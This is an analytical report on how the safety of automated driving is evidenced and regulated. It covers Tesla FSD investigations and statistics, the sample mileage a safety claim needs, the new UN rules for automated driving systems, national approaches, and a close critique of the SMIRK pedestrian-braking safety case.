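Another investigation, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents in which cars reportedly ran red lights, entered lanes for oncoming traffic or made similar errors. The incidents involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Several happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that the fault was repeatable, and Tesla has since taken action there. Forty-four of the 58 reports were complaints that members of the public submitted through a simple form.

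Electrek reports that a third federal inquiry deals with Tesla's crash reporting. In October 2026 NHTSA was also reviewing a petition about Tesla's Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers. The agency put the affected fleet at about 1,000 vehicles (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). None of these inquiries had ended in a finding that FSD is more dangerous than ordinary driving. So far, NHTSA has established that specific failures recur and that drivers may get too little warning to prevent them.

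### How much driving is needed

Suppose deaths occur independently and at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability of driving n miles without a death is then e⁻ʳⁿ. A developer who wants to show with confidence C that the true rate is below r needs this probability to be no more than 1 − C, which gives

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

For a confidence of 95 per cent, −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, so at a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is 275 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND published this result in 2016, using the American death rate of the time. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to drive that far. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate of 1.20 for 2024, which lowers the requirement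 to 250 million miles.

These figures assume that nobody dies during the test. If one person does, the developer needs about 435 million miles to support the same claim. Even a good system can easily have a death by chance in a test of 275 million miles, as the table shows.

| True death rate | Deaths expected in the test | Chance of no deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the limit | 6 | 0.2% |
| Exactly at the limit | 3 | 5% |
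| Half the limit | 1.5 | 22% |
| A tenth of the limit | 0.3 | 74% |

A system twice as safe as the limit would fail this test more than three times out of four. The table also shows that if the software is twice as dangerous as the limit, the developer should expect six people to die during the test.

Software updates make the problem worse. If a developer spreads 275 million miles evenly over ten materially different releases, each release has only 27.5 million. Even with no deaths, those miles show only that the release's fatality rate is below about 11 per 100 million miles, ten times the intended limit. The developer may add the miles together only if it can argue that the releases are about equally safe. This is plausible after a change to the screen layout, but much less so after retraining the network that detects pedestrians.

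Tesla's customers drive so much that mileage is hardly an obstacle. In 2025, cars with Tesla's latest computer drove about 1.9 billion miles under FSD in North America, according to figures in the company's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators. At that pace, the fleet covers 275 million miles in under eight weeks. Drive Tesla Canada reports 830 major collisions over about 4.4 billion miles, or one every 5.3 million. With that many collisions, chance alone would throw the rate off by only about 7 per cent either way.

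The smaller samples provide weaker evidence. Tesla reports that its engineers drove 793,000 miles with FSD in Europe without a collision that it attributes to the system. By the formula above, this shows only that the rate is below one per 265,000 miles. Software that caused a major collision every 530,000 miles, ten times as often as the North American figure, would still have a 22 per cent chance of driving that far without one. Even if nobody had died in the 63 million miles driven by European customers, that would show only that the death rate was below 4.8 per 100 million miles.

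### What the miles leave out

Large samples reduce chance errors but not systematic ones. The most important distortion in Tesla's data is that supervising drivers prevent many of the crashes the software would have caused. Suppose the software would cause a major collision every 53,000 miles if unsupervised, and drivers prevent 99 out of 100. The fleet would then have one major collision every 5.3 million miles. The rate would be the same if the software were ten times better and drivers prevented only 90 out of 100.

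Tesla acknowledges that the driver's ability to take over contributes to its collision figures, and argues that judging the software's manoeuvres alone would be wrong. This is reasonable for a product that people must supervise, but figures that depend partly on a driver provide little evidence about a Robotaxi without one.

Supervision may also be less reliable than the totals suggest. Tesla reports that the driver had received an attention warning in the seven seconds before 2.5 per cent of 513 million lane changes, or nearly 13 million. In its investigation of traffic violations, NHTSA asks whether FSD sometimes acts so unexpectedly that even an attentive driver has no time to respond.

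Customers also choose where to use the system. In North America, 63 per cent of FSD miles in 2025 were on highways, compared with 46 per cent of manually driven miles in Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. If other roads are three times as dangerous per mile, this difference alone makes FSD look 16 per cent safer. Tesla corrects for it by comparing each type of road separately, and still finds 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions with FSD.

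Tesla acknowledges that this comparison does not control for weather, darkness, heavy traffic or difficult junctions. These factors could have a large effect. Suppose drivers avoid using FSD in conditions five times as dangerous as normal, so that such conditions account for a fifth of manual miles but only a twentieth of FSD miles. FSD would then appear a third safer even if it made no difference. With these invented figures, the bias would explain most of a 40 per cent reduction, but not most of a 69 per cent reduction.

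Deliberate testing can control these conditions. Tesla also ran more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six European cities and recorded the weather and time of day. It reports no safety-critical events and a pass rate above 99 per cent, with a slightly lower rate of 98.9 per cent at roundabouts. An engineer can study each of the about 77 failures in the 6,974 roundabout tests.

How safe FSD appears also depends on which cars it is compared with. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman (2025) examined earlier figures in which Tesla compared its cars with the average American car, which is over 12 years old. On one measure, FSD looked 5.9 times safer. The advantage fell to 1.8 times when the comparison was with Teslas driven by people with active safety features on, before any correction for easier roads or different drivers. Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might show FSD to be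 safer or more dangerous. The European evidence uses the better comparison, but the other objections still apply.

Uneven reporting adds to the uncertainty, and two American senators complained about it in a letter to NHTSA in June 2026 (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Tesla counts a crash as involving FSD if the system was active within five seconds of the impact, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over to avoid a barrier and hits something eight seconds later, the crash is left out of Tesla's FSD figures. If Tesla counts it as manual driving instead, it also raises the manual crash rate with which FSD is compared.

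The senators add that Tesla receives no automatic report when a crash destroys the car's communication system. Tesla's data therefore probably omits some of the worst crashes. The same gap should affect Teslas driven manually, so it distorts the crash total more than the comparison with manual driving. NHTSA also found that limits in Tesla's data and labelling had prevented the company from identifying crashes consistently.

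Manufacturers must report certain crashes to NHTSA but not the distance their cars have driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the federal data. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, recommend that developers publish their mileage, and say that to their knowledge only Waymo had done so. They also show that a single mileage total is not enough, because the expected crash rate depends on where the cars drive. One study of self-driving cars in San Francisco found that early testing took place in areas with fewer crashes than the city average, but that after commercial service began, the cars moved to areas where the expected rate was over 30 per cent above that average.

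### Rare situations and near misses

Supporters of fleet testing reply that only a large fleet will meet enough rare situations. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) considers a hypothetical developer with 100 million miles of recorded driving and 10 million miles of road tests. An event that occurs once every 100 million miles has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the recordings and a 90 per cent chance for the road tests. If there are 50 different events this rare, about 18 will be missing from the recordings. Once the cars are in service, one of these 18 will happen every five or six million miles on average.

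A fleet that drives 1.9 billion miles a year would meet each of these events about 19 times. This is a strong reason for a company to collect scenarios while people drive normally, but a weaker reason to let unfinished software drive, because strange situations occur just as often with a person at the wheel. Customer testing adds useful scenarios only when the software's own behaviour creates them.

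Rare situations are only part of the danger. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which more than 90 per cent of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This suggests that a collection of unusual situations would miss most crashes. It doesn't show that ordinary conditions are especially risky, because they make up most driving. Liu and colleagues propose independent tests of basic driving skills, and simulations that make dangerous encounters more frequent and then correct the crash rate for this.

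Another reply is that developers can learn from near misses, which are more common than deaths, instead of waiting for deaths to occur. If there were 1,000 near misses for every death, 275,000 miles without a near miss would support the same claim as 275 million miles without a death. Koopman and Wagner argue that a developer who investigates near misses and corrects their causes can gain confidence faster than people come to harm. UL 4600 builds on the same idea with safety performance indicators, which are measurements from operation that the developer ties to claims in the safety case.

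The ratio of deaths to near misses measured with human drivers may not hold for software. If one in 100 of the software's near misses would end in a death instead of one in 1,000, the estimated number of deaths is too low by a factor of ten. The developer also has to detect the near misses. Tesla reports that automatic emergency braking intervened 74 to 84 per cent less often with FSD than with manual driving. That is encouraging, but when the cameras fail to detect the vehicle ahead, emergency braking that relies on them may not intervene either, and the near miss then goes unrecorded. Near misses are therefore more useful for finding faults than for proving that a system is safe.

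Koopman and Wagner accept that no developer can prove safety before deployment. They would let a company deploy cars after feasible testing and sound engineering, provided that it monitors them closely and responds to every incident, including near misses. They reject low initial standards justified by a promise to fix faults later. In some places the law now requires monitoring in service.

### Guidance for road tests

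SAE's recommended practice J3018, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), deals with public-road tests under trained drivers and covers the training of the people who sit in a prototype and take over when necessary. Novices should work alongside experienced testers. Managers should explain any update that changes how the car behaves, and testers should report unexpected behaviour accurately and consistently. Developers may adjust the software during a test only after a qualified person has judged that the risk is acceptable. SAE also accepts shadow mode as one way to check, before the test, that software added to a vehicle is safe.

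J3018 applies to prototypes at Levels 3 to 5 and excludes features at Levels 1 and 2, so it does not cover Tesla's customers. UL 4600 doesn't cover them either, because it is for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Neither document therefore covers a system that can drive across a city but that a customer must watch. The level depends on what the manufacturer intends the driver to do, not on what the system can do, so a company can avoid J3018's guidance on trained testers by declaring that its customers are always responsible.

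PAVE, a coalition of companies and non-profit organisations that informs the public about automated vehicles, has objected to this practice. It said that using untrained consumers to validate beta software on public roads is dangerous and inconsistent with existing guidance and industry norms, and that nobody should describe a system that needs human oversight as self-driving. PAVE's statement has no legal force, and some of its members compete with Tesla, but the objection comes from within the industry as well as from its critics.

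### What a specific standard would have to fix

A standard for customer and fleet evidence could start with the information regulators already request. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) required Tesla to give the miles driven with FSD engaged and not engaged, the software version in each incident, and a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla also had to describe how it searched for incidents and assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened. NHTSA requested this after complaints had arrived, but a standard could require companies to keep the same records from the start.

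The developer would have to describe the driving its conclusions cover and show that the recorded miles resemble it in road type, weather, light and traffic. Where customers avoid difficult conditions, the developer would have to cover those conditions with planned tests or drop its claims about them. The standard should also set one definition of a crash and one time window, and require the developer to report takeovers as well as collisions.

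Version control needs a definition of a material change. Without one, a total of several billion miles may come from software that no car still runs. A committee might say that any retraining of a network that detects people or chooses the car's path restarts the count of miles, unless the developer gives evidence that the older miles still apply. It could also require developers to release new versions to a small group of cars first.

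Consent is harder to regulate, because only customers can agree to take part. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 struck a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The car was reportedly using a driver-assistance system (The Straits Times, *Tesla crash under investigation in US*, 2026), and NHTSA is investigating. Whatever the cause, the victim had no say in how the car was driving. A standard could require clear information for customers and an independent review on behalf of everyone else, much as medical trials need approval from an ethics committee.

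Customers who supervise unfinished software should also receive some of the training that J3018 recommends for professionals. At a minimum, they could practise taking over, learn about known failures such as glare, and get another briefing when an update changes the car's behaviour. A free trial started by tapping the screen would not provide this training. If a company considers this impractical for millions of people, it could keep new versions in shadow mode or with paid testers for longer.

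Stopping rules have to cover good results as well as bad ones. The developer should decide in advance when it will count the results, because otherwise it can wait for a favourable period. Software with a fatality rate exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, but the chance that at least one of ten such periods has no deaths is 40 per cent.

The developer should also decide what will make it withdraw a release. If it expects one major collision every five million miles, it should see about two in the first ten million. If that rate is right, six or more would occur less than 2 per cent of the time, so the developer could withdraw the release at six. But if the true rate were three times as high, the count would reach six only about 55 per cent of the time. The developer should therefore also withdraw a release for a repeatable fault, such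 as several cars running a red light at the same junction, even if there have been fewer than six collisions.

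## What vehicle regulations now require

Some duties that a standard for fleet evidence could impose are becoming law for self-driving cars. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the rules' supporters.

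The rules exist in two legal forms with essentially the same technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty in which countries approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty in which each country writes the requirements into its own law. According to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an explainer by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the GTR works both with type approval and in countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

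Neither form takes effect everywhere at once. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country in the 1998 treaty should start its national process for adopting a GTR, but can decline if it gives WP.29 its reasons in writing. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) issued a notice on 30 July giving members of the 1958 treaty six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

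UN Regulation No. 185 covers Levels 3 to 5, so it does not apply to Tesla's customers, who supervise a Level 2 system. UL 4600 and SAE's guidance for test drivers do not apply to them either. UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver assistance.

### The safety case as a legal requirement

The new rules require a manufacturer to have a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the life of the automated driving system. Auditors must examine these procedures. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case showing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

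Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on these two elements and on in-service monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". The remark is in a session report reproduced in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs. The law firm Sidley reads the text the same way in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which describes a safety-case approach with no single performance figure that every vehicle must reach.

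The rules require the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats this driver as a general concept, lets manufacturers explain how they apply it, and does not presume that any approach is better than another.

Two manufacturers could therefore aim for quite different levels of safety, as they could under HORIBA MIRA's advice. Suppose human drivers in a city have 10 serious crashes per 100 million kilometres, 3 of which involve drink, drugs or exhaustion. One manufacturer excludes those crashes and sets its limit at about 7. Another bases its limit on the safer half of all drivers and sets it at 4. Both can say that their benchmark is a competent and careful driver, and an assessor who prefers the lower figure cannot cite any text to support it.

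The finished guidance went to WP.29 in November 2026. It may narrow such differences in practice, but GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an earlier draft as introducing no new obligations, so it would be hard to justify refusing an approval using the guidance alone.

Inconsistencies in Regulation 185 also weaken the assessor's position. In September 2026 the United Kingdom submitted a paper on them, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises. Some requirements have no provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions match no requirement. A manufacturer could reasonably ask why it should satisfy a check that corresponds to none of its duties. The United Kingdom asked whether to align, simplify or remove the section on assessment.

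### Test scenarios and coverage

Regulation 185 is more specific about tests. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs. The manufacturer must describe how it identifies, generates and selects scenarios, including normal driving, dangerous situations and failures of the vehicle's equipment. It must also give the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", where ODD is the operational design domain. Assessors then check whether simulation, track tests and road tests together support the safety case, and can reject it if the tests don't reasonably cover foreseeable conditions.

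The paragraphs of the regulation that Foretellix quotes support the point that a manufacturer can't submit a total mileage without showing which conditions those miles cover. They don't support Foretellix's broader claim that miles driven are not evidence, and road testing is one of the three kinds of testing that count. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in making the requirement sound demanding.

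The manufacturer still chooses the metric, and that choice can greatly change the result. Suppose a company describes its operational design domain with ten conditions, such as light, rain and clothing, each with five possible values.

| What "100 per cent coverage" means | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Every value appears in at least one test | 5 |
| Every pair of values appears together in at least one test | At least 25 |
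| Every combination of all ten values appears | 9,765,625 |

If a test set covers each condition but not every pair of conditions, dusk might appear only with light clothing and dark clothing only at noon, so no test would include a man in a dark coat at dusk. A test set that covers every pair would include him, but perhaps only once. The regulation requires the company to disclose its coverage metric, so an assessor could discover that "full coverage" meant five tests, but would still have to argue that five is unreasonable.

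The regulation also lists behaviours of other road users that a vehicle may meet, but even this list is hard to specify precisely. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". Experts noted that an annex already describes animal behaviour as specifically as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some asked whether the change would require vehicles to respond to insects, and the expert group postponed the decision.

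### Simulation and confirmatory tests

UN News reports that test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria. A proposal of 10 June 2026, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would add a paragraph to the GTR under which manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. Such a record would have been useful for the TIGARS golf cart's simulator. The proposed paragraph does not specify how closely a simulated camera image must resemble a real one.

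Regulators have not settled how to grade credibility either. At a workshop on using simulation in place of physical tests in other UN regulations, participants discussed a British and European proposal based on Regulation 185. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, safety margins and assessors' qualifications among the unresolved issues.

Assessors can carry out confirmatory tests instead of relying entirely on the manufacturer's results. According to the European Commission, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the test scenarios depend on the driving feature, its operational design domain and the safety case, and the assessor may consider the manufacturer's claims. For example, if a company claims that its car detects pedestrians at dusk, the assessor can test that. A few dozen encounters can show that a claim is exaggerated, but they are too few to confirm that the car meets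 a strict one.

### Monitoring after sale

Manufacturers will have to monitor and report on how their vehicles perform in service. Each vehicle must also carry a data storage system for automated driving, which records data around safety-related events. With these records, a safety case can be corrected after approval. For example, a company that predicted one serious crash per ten million kilometres would have to keep collecting data that could show the actual rate is higher.

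In October 2026 the European Commission presented a study of safety performance indicators, the operational measurements that UL 4600 also uses. The researchers examined 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes in SHRP2, a large collection of recordings of ordinary American drivers, and measured how well simple quantities separated crashes from normal driving. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time left before a collision scored 0.832.

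These are good scores, but crashes are so rare that most warnings would be false. With a score of 0.883, a threshold that catches 80 per cent of crashes might also flag 20 per cent of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 10,000 ends in a crash, only about one flagged stretch in 2,500 would contain one. The indicators could help a company decide which recordings to look at first, or notice that a new release follows other cars more closely than the old one, but they would be a poor basis for ordering a recall. The recordings also show human drivers, and software may get into trouble in different ways.

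Regulators are already working on gaps in these duties. The Commission's proposals of October 2026, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), include an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Software can cause such failures because every car running the same release can make the same mistake at the same time. The draft terms of reference for a separate group on event data recorders include the survival of data in fires after a crash (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). This would help preserve data from the kind of severe crash that two American senators feared was missing from Tesla's figures.

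### What approval authorities lack for trained models

WP.29 is still collecting guidance on machine learning. In March 2025 the United Kingdom and Germany proposed a working group on artificial intelligence because manufacturers were presenting vehicles with AI in safety-critical functions. They wrote that approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how companies develop such systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025) records that WP.29 set up the group at the same session. A year later, Sweden's representative said that WP.29 would have to clarify in the longer term how authorities should assess the use of AI.

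The group's mandate, as revised in 2026, is to write a reference document with guiding questions and answers. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* describes an incomplete version from June 2026. The draft lists seven risks that are present throughout an AI system's life, including poor documentation and weak governance, and gives examples of ways to manage them. WP.29 has extended the mandate by a year, until June 2027. Regulation 185 should have been in force for about five months by then, so the first authorities to apply it will probably have to judge trained detectors without the document.

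Governments disagree about what should follow. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" in addition to the safety management system. Auditors would examine how a company handles data, develops and checks models, controls changes and monitors results. Individual products would not need AI tests, and authorities would not have to approve a model again after each update.

Another paper on AI in vehicle safety systems, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained model as a new version that the manufacturer must validate, verify and have assessed again. A company that retrains its pedestrian detector every two weeks could therefore need 26 assessments a year. The Dutch approach would be far quicker, but a company with excellent procedures might still release a version that misses people in wheelchairs more often than the last one. Auditors would see the problem only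 if the procedures included a separate test for wheelchair users. A compromise would be to let audited companies release updates themselves if each version passes a fixed set of tests for the groups most at risk.

In the same month, Japan raised a different difficulty, concerning end-to-end systems, in which a single model handles the whole driving task from camera image to steering. Japan pointed out in its paper that investigators may be unable to see why such a model made a decision, reproduce the decision or find the root cause of an accident. It proposed identifying and discussing the issues, including possible requirements specific to these systems, and then amending the rules. ISO 26262's software rules also fit such systems poorly.

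The United Kingdom and its Vehicle Certification Agency are considering whether authorities could approve a supplier's driving system separately from the car, as they already do with tyres and lamps. Carmakers that buy the same system would then avoid repeating the whole assessment. Their paper warns that requirements may be hard to split between the system and the car, that companies may withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. With a trained system, the supplier would hold the training data, while the carmaker would decide where to mount the cameras.

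The table summarises how far the UN rules go on each kind of evidence.

| Matter | What the rules fix | What the manufacturer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test scenarios | A documented method | Which scenarios to include |
| Coverage of the operational design domain | A record of the metric and target | The metric and the target |
| Simulation | Credibility criteria and a record of limitations | The tools and how to use them |
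| Overall safety | A benchmark without a number | How to measure a competent and careful driver |
| Operation after sale | Monitoring, reporting and data storage | Many of the indicators |

A manufacturer that relies on a formal proof or an AI-drafted hazard analysis would presumably include it in the safety case. The assessor would then have to ask the usual questions about what the proof covers and which hazards the analysis omits.

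### The European Union

The European Union regulated fully automated vehicles before the UN did, and its Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 already contained most of the same elements as the UN rules. The regulation's recitals (EUR-Lex) mention a safety management system, criteria for judging the manufacturer's safety concept and the results of virtual tests, and a duty to report data from vehicles in use. They also call for set parameters for traffic scenarios, which makes that part of the regulation more prescriptive than a pure safety-case approach.

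A footnote in the original 2022 text, which the Commission amended in March 2026, gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative criterion for overall risk, but allows manufacturers to propose other measures. At an average of 50 km/h, that is one death per 500 million kilometres, just over a quarter of the American average of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. Proving by driving alone that a vehicle meets the criterion would take about 30 million hours, or 1.5 billion kilometres, without a death. The figure applies to the whole vehicle, so the developer still has to work out what it implies for a pedestrian detector.

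The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies only indirectly to components covered by vehicle type approval. It amended the type-approval laws so that the Commission must take the Act's rules for high-risk AI, a class that includes many safety components, into account when it writes technical requirements for AI safety components. Those rules cover risk management, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, among other things. They also require training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

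A carmaker therefore has to meet the Act's data requirements only where the Commission has written them into vehicle law. This avoids two overlapping approval procedures and lets engineers adapt general rules to cars. When Britain and Germany proposed the UN group, they similarly warned that cross-industry AI rules made in one region may not suit the automotive sector. However, this approach delays the requirements, and "take into account" leaves the Commission considerable freedom. Even if the Commission copied the data rules word for word, a phrase like "sufficiently representative" would not specify how many images of wheelchair users a training set needs.

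### China, the United States and the United Kingdom

China is going further than the UN text. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that in January 2026 China's representative told the UN working party on automated vehicles that its national regulation was based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions. China's mandatory standards could therefore become the best test of the argument for specific rules. If they set limits that a safety case alone would not, other countries could compare how quickly vehicles reach the market and how often they crash, and see whether the limits become outdated as quickly as critics of prescriptive rules expect.

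The United States supported the GTR, but its federal rules are moving more slowly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a research project on how 81 federal standards apply to new designs such as automated vehicles. That work removes obstacles, such as a test written for vehicles with a steering wheel, but does not set requirements for how well a vehicle must drive.

NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on driving itself. It began collecting comments on 31 July 2026 and plans to continue for a year. The possible chapters, which include safety management, the safety case, testing and data monitoring, closely match the UN rules, but a company could ignore them. The main binding duty for vehicles in service is crash reporting, which does not include mileage. Many state officials seem comfortable with flexible rules. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA,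 2026) supported the GTR's focus on performance rather than prescription.

In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is close to both the UN benchmark and the advice that HORIBA MIRA and its partners gave the government in 2022. The Act leaves the technical detail to the safety principles and later regulations.

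### Pass marks for narrower functions

Regulators still use pass marks for functions narrow enough to test directly, including the automatic pedestrian braking that SMIRK performs. In November 2026, a UN group on emergency braking agreed to prioritize night tests with pedestrians. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group discussed lighting levels, scenarios and test dummy design, and it plans for new requirements to enter into force in September 2028, with a transition of two or three years. NHTSA's 2024 rule on emergency braking also includes pedestrian tests in daylight and darkness.

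An obvious weakness of these tests is that a carmaker knows the dummy, the speeds and the lighting in advance, and can make sure that its detector handles them. But the tests still set a minimum for performance in the dark, whatever the company argues in its documents. They also don't depend on how the detector works, so a new kind of network doesn't make them obsolete. The concern that specific rules lock in old technology therefore applies much less to these tests than to a rule about network design.

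It is odd that a supervised car may have to pass a fixed pedestrian test at night while a driverless car is judged mainly on an argument that it is safe, called a safety case. The usual justification is that a driverless car meets too many situations for any list of tests to cover. That is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but a committee could still require every driverless car to pass a short list of them, whatever its safety case.

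### How voluntary standards fill the gap

The UN rules leave so much to the safety case that authorities will need another measure of good practice, and voluntary standards are the obvious source. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the UN group's reading list includes ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600. The Dutch proposal also builds on industry standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, a general standard for managing AI.

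A company that can show it conforms to ISO/PAS 8800 will probably find it easier to persuade an authority that its data and training were sound. However, a company can comply with both ISO/PAS 8800 and the UN rules with no limit on missed pedestrians other than the one it sets itself.

ISO could provide more specific help. On 2 June 2026, it began a technical report on methods and metrics for evaluating AI safety in vehicles, according to DIN's project page *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The report will set no requirements, but agreed definitions of a miss and an encounter would at least let authorities compare two companies' figures.

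WP.29 could also add its own requirements. Its working group plans at least two rounds of amendments to the UN rules, with drafts by January 2028 and final proposals by January 2029. The group will first meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the agenda includes end-to-end systems (GlobalAutoRegs). If the group adopts rules for these systems on this timetable, Regulation 185 will have been in force for about two years by the time the final text is ready.

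## What happened when teams applied these standards

Regulators are relying on voluntary standards to fill the gaps in their own rules, so it matters how those standards have worked in practice. Published trials show that teams can follow them and that careful work sometimes exposes defects. But a team can complete every template without finding a fault, and a fault it does find might never have caused a crash. None of the trials described below measured crashes on public roads.

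### SMIRK's safety case

SMIRK, the pedestrian braking prototype, is the easiest example for an outsider to check. Its developers followed ISO 21448 and AMLAS, the University of York's method, and produced all 34 items of evidence that AMLAS prescribes. They published the safety case with the code and about 185 gigabytes of images. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes it as, to the developers' knowledge, the first completely transparent safety case of its kind.

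SMIRK runs only in a simulator. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a trained network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the outlier detector, then checks whether the part of the image containing the object resembles the training data. If it doesn't, SMIRK ignores the object. This is meant to prevent ghost braking for objects such as traffic cones.

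The developers made the images by sending eight human figures through 616 scenarios each, varying their speed, direction and distance. They added 100 scenarios with simple shapes such as cones and pyramids. They used three of the human figures for training, two for internal tests and three for the final verification (a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker). Engineers who had not helped develop the model ran the verification.

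The table compares the main results with the limits in SMIRK's specification.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With outlier detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

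The first three rows give shares of all images, including those that show only a shape, so even a perfect detector would score only about 96 per cent in the first row.

Without the outlier detector, SMIRK exceeds its limit for false detections. With it, false detections within 80 metres fall from 330 to 23, but images with missed pedestrians rise from 210 to 2,972. The detector therefore adds nine missed images for every false detection it removes. Some of the false detections were also harmless, because they were of real children for whom braking would have been correct. The developers counted a detection as false if the network's box overlapped too little with the true outline, which often happened with distant children.

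In the last row, the specification allows two or more misses in 1 per cent of sequences, but the developers' results table allows 3 per cent. The measured rate of 2.3 per cent meets the limit in the results table but not the one in the specification, and the developers concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. The measured rate is also evidence that errors in successive frames are not independent. If the misses had been spread at random over the images, only about 0.4 per cent of sequences would have contained two or more.

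### The construction worker

The published counts for each figure reveal a larger problem. Each of the three verification figures appears in about 69,300 images, at all distances.

| Figure | Images missed by detector alone | Images missed with outlier detector |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

The construction worker accounts for 92 per cent of the misses that the outlier detector adds. The developers trained the detector on a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in business casual clothes. The construction worker, in his work clothes, probably differs more from these figures than the other two test figures do.

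Nearly all the misses of the construction worker also occurred close to the car. SMIRK had 2,927 misses within 50 metres, and the woman and the child together account for at most 336 of them, which leaves at least 2,591 for the construction worker. That is more than 8 per cent of the close images of him if all three figures appear equally often at that range, which is likely because they went through the same scenarios. SMIRK therefore appears to exceed its 7 per cent limit for the construction worker, although the average over all three figures is well below it. The developers checked the limits separately for the child, whom they considered the most difficult case, but not for the construction worker.

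These errors could be more serious because SMIRK is designed to ignore an object for the rest of the encounter once the outlier detector has rejected it. One bad image could therefore prevent the car from braking at all. The car braked in all four system test scenarios that included the construction worker, but four successes are weak evidence against a problem that affects one image in twelve.

SMIRK's developers published results for each group, but a group can exceed a limit unnoticed if the limit applies only to the average. The case therefore suggests that a standard could require every group to meet the limit separately, which is a more precise rule than requiring developers to publish each group's results.

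### Passing a test and still hitting the pedestrian

The developers also tested the complete braking system. They chose 25 scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions, so that every pair of conditions was covered. SMIRK began to brake at the first opportunity in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second (58 km/h). Braking slowed the car only to 15.99 metres per second before it hit the pedestrian.

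Both scenarios count as passes because the requirement is to start braking. That is a fair way to judge the detector, since no detector could have made the car stop in time. But a developer making a claim about the whole vehicle should report how often the car hit someone and at what speed.

The simulator also limits what the tests can show about ghost braking. A camera on a real road records dogs, signs, shadows and bins, and a detector has to learn that none of them is a pedestrian. In SMIRK's simulated world, nothing but the moving clouds appears unless a script puts it there. The developers had to add images of cylinders to the training data before the network could tell people from simple shapes. SMIRK never braked for a shape in the system tests, but this is little evidence of how it would treat a dog. The developers also gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and warn that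 more realistic ones might have changed the results.

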